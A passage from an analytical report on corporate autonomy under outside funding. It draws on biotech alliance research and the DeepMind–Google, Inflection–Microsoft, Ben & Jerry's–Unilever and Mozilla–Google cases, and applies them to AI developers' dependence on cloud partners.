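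The effect is small. In one of the regressions, which also control for patents and the state of the stock market, each extra $100 million of shareholders' equity went with about 1.1 fewer rights for the financing company. A firm with almost no equity gave up a little under ten of the 25 rights. But hardly any of these firms had $100 million in equity. Repligen, which made antibody drugs, had total assets of $41 million, well above the average, and the matching estimate for assets implies that this reduced the rights it gave up by only about a third of one right. The regressions explain only about 5% of the differences between contracts, so money had a reliable effect, but other factors mattered much more.

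The financing company tended to get more rights when there were more patents related to the project, but only if the research firm had little money. Lerner and Merges thought this raised doubts about whether the two sides were designing contracts to maximise their combined value. If the same holds for AI, a developer with an excellent model and no cash would be in the weakest position.

One of the 25 rights, the right to "shelve" a project, resembles the power to hold back a model. Most of the contracts gave this right to the financing company. For each of the other rights, at least 86% of the contracts that gave it to the financing company also let that company shelve the project. A drug company could therefore stop work that the small firm wanted to continue, so dependence on a partner can delay a product as well as speed it up.

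Negotiations with larger partners went differently for three firms that Lerner and Merges examined closely. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs in the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. It had broken several loan covenants and couldn't sell shares. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, the right to license any ALZA product and a veto over its other alliances.

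In March 1991 ImmuLogic, an allergy-drug firm, was short of money and feared that a drug company would drag out talks until it was desperate, so it sold shares to the public first. Seven months after the sale it signed an alliance that gave it an equal say in American marketing. In a 1992 deal with Eli Lilly, Repligen accepted a lower royalty than it had expected in return for keeping control of manufacturing and charging Lilly more for the drug than it thought the drug would cost to make. Lilly cancelled the project in 1995, citing its own priorities, and the rights Repligen had kept couldn't oblige it to continue.

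Ciba-Geigy had nearly every formal right over ALZA that a partner could want, but it couldn't get ALZA's laboratory to do as it asked. The researchers went round Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored them, and in November 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and sold its shares back.

### Alliances signed when money was scarce

Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter*, used 200 alliances from the same years to compare good and bad times for raising money. When investors were buying few biotechnology shares, small firms relied more on drug companies to fund research. Contracts from those periods tended to give the drug company more control, according to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, and the projects were less likely to produce an approved drug.

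Lerner and Tsai's *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter* (2000), the working paper behind the study, finds that the alliances that did badly were those signed when funding was scarce and that gave the drug company most of the control. The two sides were more likely to renegotiate these contracts if the stock market later recovered, which fits the idea that the small firm had accepted the terms because it had no choice. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly rewrote their contract in 2025 and 2026, after other investors had become keen to fund OpenAI.

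Alliances with larger partners can also help small firms. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough (2002), in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*, found that drugs developed jointly were more likely to advance through trials than drugs developed by a single company. Firms that signed alliances also got higher valuations from investors afterwards. The harm seems to come from giving away control under pressure, rather than from having a large partner.

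A partner's right to end an agreement may be reasonable. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) examined 580 biotechnology research agreements and found that the financing company was more likely to have an option to end the deal when the contract couldn't specify the research in advance. In the paper's theory, the option stops researchers from spending the money on other projects, and the financing company doesn't abuse it because using it is expensive. When other customers are waiting for the machines, much of that protection against abuse is missing from SpaceX's right to leave its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

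These studies are limited as evidence about AI in two ways. Regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, so even a drug company with full control can't skip the safety trials, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when testing is finished. The studies also count an approved drug as a success and a dropped one as a failure, even if the partners dropped it because it was dangerous.

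### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for about $600 million. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that Google had to create an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on interviews with 25 people, reported that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by making games. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, wanted Google's money and computers without losing control.

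One of Hodson's sources said that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. Like the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the agreement gave strong power over a system nobody had built and left Google in charge of everything DeepMind made in the meantime. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the board did anything. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had met and that its discussions were confidential.

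DeepMind could hardly have survived without its owner. In 2017 it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. But Hodson thought it had some protection, because its researchers were loyal to Hassabis, its successes brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive until December 2019, sympathised with its aims.

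Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, was the first product to move from DeepMind to Google. In 2016 DeepMind had promised never to link patients' records to Google's accounts or services, and had appointed a panel of outsiders to review the work. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and moved the Streams team into it, and the panel closed. Google didn't get the data automatically, because the hospitals had to agree to new contracts, but DeepMind no longer ran the product it had made the promise about.

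For years DeepMind's founders asked Google for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* links the tension to DeepMind's large losses, which Google was covering while wanting some return.

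Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt not to fall behind competitors. Hassabis ran the combined group, so he gained influence over Google's main AI products even though DeepMind was no longer a separate unit.

In 2026, the Pentagon asked Google for the same unrestricted terms that Anthropic was refusing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to stop the deal while working there as a research scientist. About 250 staff signed a petition within a day or two. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract wording and oversight rules and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Google signed in late April. By Turner's account, the contract placed weaker limits on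 autonomous weapons and surveillance than OpenAI's contract did. This is one former employee's version, and Turner admits that readers can't check the descriptions of private conversations.

The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that this sort of thing wouldn't happen. Fortune reported on 5 August that he was stepping down as chief executive. He became chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to Newsquawk's *Google DeepMind (GOOGL) stepping down as CEO to be Chair*. No public evidence connects the change with the military contract.

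Google, which doesn't depend on outside clouds, accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic, which does, refused them. Who had the final say inside each company mattered more here than who supplied its computers, although Google also had less to lose by agreeing because it had already dropped its public pledge against weapons work in February 2025.

### Inflection and Microsoft

Microsoft took over most of the important parts of Inflection without buying the company. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and made a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, co-founded it in 2022. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its models were good, but Pi had only about a million daily users and didn't earn enough to pay for the computing Inflection needed to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

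In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, the co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff to run its own consumer AI products. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to the company's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. A new chief executive turned the company towards business customers, and in August it limited free use of Pi.

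As far as is publicly known, Microsoft had never promised Inflection any independence. The founders seem to have left voluntarily. Their company was struggling, they had an attractive offer, and Inflection's board approved the licence. Microsoft's investment probably made the deal easier to arrange, but a company with no stake could have made the same offer. In the following months, Amazon made a similar deal with the AI start-up Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

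In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, which helped to reverse the board's decision to remove Sam Altman. Staff at Inflection later accepted a similar offer from Microsoft. Rules about shares, trusts and directors apply to a company but not to staff who leave it. Anthropic's founders can't lose a shareholder vote, but the people who test its models could still leave.

The UK's CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and the accompanying licence together as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team with its know-how. It cleared the deal in September 2024 after finding that Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Merger law can therefore apply when a company hires another's staff, but it protects competition, not a developer's plans for its product.

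### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a far stronger written promise than DeepMind did. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with the main responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity. Most of the board's members choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

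This arrangement lasted about two decades without a public break, while Ben & Jerry's campaigned on issues such as climate change, refugees and police violence. In July 2021 the company announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states moved their pension money out of Unilever in response. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local licensee, who kept selling in the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

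The board sued, saying that the sale needed its consent. In August 2022, Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale because he didn't think the board had shown harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The two sides settled that December on confidential terms. Unilever hadn't overruled the decision announced in 2021, but the decision had little practical effect because it didn't bind the new owner.

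In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of breaking the settlement by blocking public statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza and supported student protesters. In March 2025 it added a claim that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism and without the consultation the merger agreement required. Unilever denied the claims. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September and said the independence the founders had negotiated was gone.

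Unilever then put its ice-cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum had already said that Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, no longer met the criteria for the job, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Magnum also introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which ruled out Mittal and other long-serving members. The lawsuit was still running at the start of 2026.

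OpenAI's safety committee, like Ben & Jerry's independent board, decides one kind of question inside a company with outside owners. The committee has stronger backing because the OpenAI Foundation also appoints the company's directors, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board couldn't choose the chief executive who had to carry out its decisions. But Microsoft might be able to use its licence to bypass the committee, much as Unilever bypassed the board by selling Ben & Jerry's Israeli business.

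### Mozilla and Google

A nonprofit foundation owns Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, but most of Mozilla's income comes from Google. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this comes from Google, which makes roughly 77% of the total.

Firefox nevertheless has policies that Google probably would not have chosen. Since 2019 it has blocked many companies' tracking cookies by default, and in 2022 it began confining every site's cookies to that site. Advertising companies, including Google, use tracking cookies to follow people across the web. The strongest ad blockers also rely on a browser feature that Google removed from Chrome but Mozilla kept in Firefox.

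Critics reply that Mozilla protects users from other companies but not from Google, its main customer. Most people never change the default search engine, so their searches go to Google, and Firefox doesn't block ordinary adverts unless the user installs an extension. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb also complained to a regulator that Mozilla had switched on a tool for measuring adverts in Firefox without asking users. Because the tool was for advertisers in general, this is better evidence that Mozilla depends on advertising than that it obeys Google.

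Mozilla says that users can easily change the search engine and that most of them prefer Google. Its experience with Yahoo is some evidence for this. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the American default under a five-year contract, but many people switched back to Google, and Mozilla ended the contract early, in 2017. Microsoft's Bing was another option, but Muhlheim said that it would earn Mozilla less money than Google does.

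Mozilla's dependence on Google may show more clearly in what it asks governments to do. After Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the US Justice Department wanted to ban payments like those Google makes to Mozilla. Mozilla opposed the ban, and its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, warned that it could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla had a sound argument that the ban would hurt a small competitor more than Google, but it was also defending its main customer's right to keep paying it. In September 2025 Mehta allowed the payments but banned exclusive contracts. He later limited default deals to one year, so Google can now seek different terms every year.

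Google's lack of incentive to threaten Mozilla helps explain Mozilla's freedom. Firefox has only a few percent of the world's browser users, so Google would gain little by forcing it to accept tracking cookies, and doing so would look very bad in a monopoly case. Amazon and Google have much more at stake when Anthropic launches a model. Anthropic also can't run anything without their machines, whereas Mozilla depends on Google only for payments.

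### Ownership is different from dependence

| Case | What the partner promised | Relationship | What changed hands | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | An ethics board, with power over AGI | Google owned it | The Streams app, then limits on military use | Google's ordinary powers as owner |
| Inflection | No independence that the public knows of | Microsoft was an investor | What its staff would build | Job offers and a licence |
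| Ben & Jerry's | An independent board for its social mission | Unilever owned it | Sales in the occupied territories | Sale of the Israeli business |
| Mozilla | Payment for the default search position | Google is a customer | Nothing clearly documented | |

Two of the four were acquisitions, and an owner can decide anything it hasn't signed away. Google could reorganise DeepMind without threatening to take away its computers, and DeepMind could resist only through the review agreement, staff loyalty and the founders' willingness to leave. These cases are therefore a poor guide to what Amazon could make Anthropic do with non-voting shares, but a better one to how long a promise of independence lasts inside a larger company.

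A partner that doesn't own a company needs another way to influence it, such as a contract, a threat, or an offer to its staff. At Inflection, the founders, the board and each employee had to agree, so the outcome was less of a defeat for the company's leaders than DeepMind's was for its own. That difference may not have mattered to users of Pi.

ALZA is a mixed case because Ciba-Geigy had voting control but couldn't use it. An owner has the right to give orders, but research depends on people who may not follow them. Google had a similar problem with DeepMind's staff and solved it over about nine years, partly by waiting.

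### Remembered failures

People usually remember cases like these four because of a dispute. Journalists wrote about DeepMind's ethics board because it seemed to have failed, and about Ben & Jerry's board mostly when it went to court. A subsidiary that keeps its promised freedom for 20 years attracts no investigation. Someone choosing cases in 2020 would have counted Ben & Jerry's as a success.

Studying only the dependent organisations that survived can cause the opposite error, making them seem more independent than they usually are. Mozilla is famous for defending its independence, while browsers that accepted a search company's wishes and then disappeared are harder to find. The Business of Biotechnology notes that Lerner and Merges used a random sample, so the biotechnology studies suffer less from both problems. A similar study of AI could list every developer that took a large investment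 from a cloud provider between 2019 and 2024 and record who made the later decisions about each developer's models. The list would include companies such as Cohere and Mistral, which reporters cover far less than OpenAI.

### What seems to protect autonomy

The evidence is strongest that having other sources of money helps the smaller partner keep control, because it comes from hundreds of contracts as well as single cases. It also matters when the firm raises the money. ImmuLogic did so before it negotiated, but a firm that does so afterwards depends on its partner agreeing to reopen the contract. Anthropic listed on the stock market in 2026, after signing its largest cloud contracts, so it can use the new money to refuse new demands but not to improve the terms it has already agreed.

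Written vetoes have had mixed results. Ben & Jerry's had a detailed one and went to court to defend it, which DeepMind never did in public. A veto seems weakest when the partner can get the same result in a way the drafters didn't cover, such as selling a business or changing who may sit on the board. Enforcing a veto also takes money. Ben & Jerry's lawyers said in 2022 that Unilever, the company the independent directors were suing, had stopped paying them.

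A larger partner's need for a smaller organisation can strongly protect the smaller one, but that need can fade without any change in the contract. Google needed DeepMind's researchers most when it had few comparable teams of its own, and could refuse their requests more easily once it had built Google Brain into a large laboratory. Similarly, after Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, it had its own people to build models that compete with OpenAI's.
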